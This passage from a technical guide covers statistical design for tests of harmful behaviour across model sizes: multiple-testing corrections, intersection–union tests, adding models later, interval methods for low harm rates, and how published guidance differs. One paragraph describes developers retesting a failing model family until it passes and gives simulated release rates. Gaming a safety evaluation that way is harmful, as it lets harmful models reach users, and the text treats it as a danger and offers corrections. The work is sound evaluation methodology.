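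With ten kinds of harm, the smallest p-value must be below 0.005. Detecting the rise from 2% to 4% at that level takes about 1,360 independent prompts per size for each kind of harm, nearly twice as many as before. If fraud is the only primary outcome, the developer can test it at the full 5% level and apply Holm's correction to the other nine. If a rise in any of the ten would lead the developer to hold back a model, the correction should cover all ten.

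Hua and West used the Benjamini–Hochberg method for 763 tests, including their trend tests. This method limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, which suits a broad survey. A developer deciding whether to hold back a model would usually want a stricter method that limits the chance of any false finding.

The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests when it must show that the slope is tolerable for every kind of harm. If the slope for malware is too steep, the family can be approved only if the malware test wrongly passes it, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other tests there are. Zhang and colleagues apply this standard method, called an intersection–union test, to model updates.

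Requiring all the tests to succeed lowers power. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of showing a tolerable slope, the chance that all ten succeed is only 11%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,560 prompts per model size for each kind of harm. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on recognising handwritten digits, no updated model passed, because the tests had too little power.

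### Adding a larger model later

A year later, the developer trains a sixth model, with 243 billion parameters, adds it to the data and repeats the trend test. If all six models are equally harmful, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The two tests share five models, so their $Z$ values correlate at 0.76, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 7.8%. A seventh model and a third test would raise that chance to about 10%.

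The same problem arises in clinical trials when researchers analyse the data several times as patients join, and the same solutions apply. If the developer expects to add one more size, it can use a threshold of about 1.86 in both tests instead of 1.64, which keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5%. Alternatively, it can make the first test very strict and save most of the 5% for the second. It has to choose between these options before the first test.

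If the developer didn't plan for a sixth model, it can write a new plan with a narrower question, such as whether the 243B model is more harmful than the 81B model. Using new prompts keeps the answer independent of the earlier result. The developer should also keep the original outputs, because a new judge will have to rescore the outputs from every model size if the old judge is no longer available.

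A more dangerous practice is to retrain a family that fails the tolerable-slope test and retest it on the same prompts until it passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer that tries 100 model versions, all slightly too harmful, and releases any that passes at the 5% level. The developer released a harmful version 97.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of versions reduced this to 3.0%. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating each repair as a new attempt, with either new data or a repeat-testing scheme chosen in advance.

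### Where the published guidance disagrees

General guidance on statistics for model evaluation has grown quickly, but little of it deals with trends or harmful behaviour. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends defining in advance what a test measures, checking statistical power and validating automated judges against human judgements. But it mainly covers capability tests and explicitly excludes red teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover most of what the fraud test involves.

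NAAIMES says that every model should always be scored the same way, but that prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find the most each model can do. The fraud test also keeps prompts and settings the same, because it measures what ordinary users would get. A test of what a determined attacker could get might use the prompts that work best on each size, and could find a different trend.

The sharpest disagreement is about error bars. Miller recommends standard errors based on the normal curve, adjusted for clusters when needed. On one reading test, the adjustment tripled the standard error. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reply that these intervals are too narrow for small tests and have zero width when a model gets every question right or wrong. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5%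 of the time. Adjusting for clusters didn't fix this in small samples. They recommend Bayesian intervals, or Wilson's interval for a simple proportion.

The accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the harm rate as well as the number of prompts. Bowyer and colleagues simulated scores spread evenly between 0 and 100%, but harm rates are usually close to zero, where the approximation is less accurate. At a true harm rate of 3%, the normal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time with 100 prompts, and about 93% with 1,000. Wilson's interval, adjusted for clustering, is therefore the better of the simple methods for the individual harm rates in the fraud test. The normal approximation is accurate enough for the trend statistic because that statistic combines about 150 harmful outputs.

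When a model produces no harmful outputs, a safety claim should use an exact upper bound on the harm rate, because it errs on the side of caution. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. But if none of 1,000 outputs is harmful, Wilson's one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.27%, and a model with that harm rate would produce no harmful outputs in 6.7% of such samples, more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow.

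*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The usual standard error is valid for all similar questions but too large for the fixed set. NIST favours mixed models, which give narrower intervals but require more assumptions. The fraud test is meant to apply to the whole pool of prompts, so its standard error has to include the differences between scenarios. An earlier draft, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers more broadly how to choose, run and report benchmark tests.

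Researchers also differ on how strict a non-inferiority test should be. *SafeStart* uses a one-sided 5% level, as the fraud test does, while *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2.5%. At 2.5%, the developer would need about 910 independent prompts per size, instead of 720, to have an 80% chance of showing that a flat trend is tolerable.
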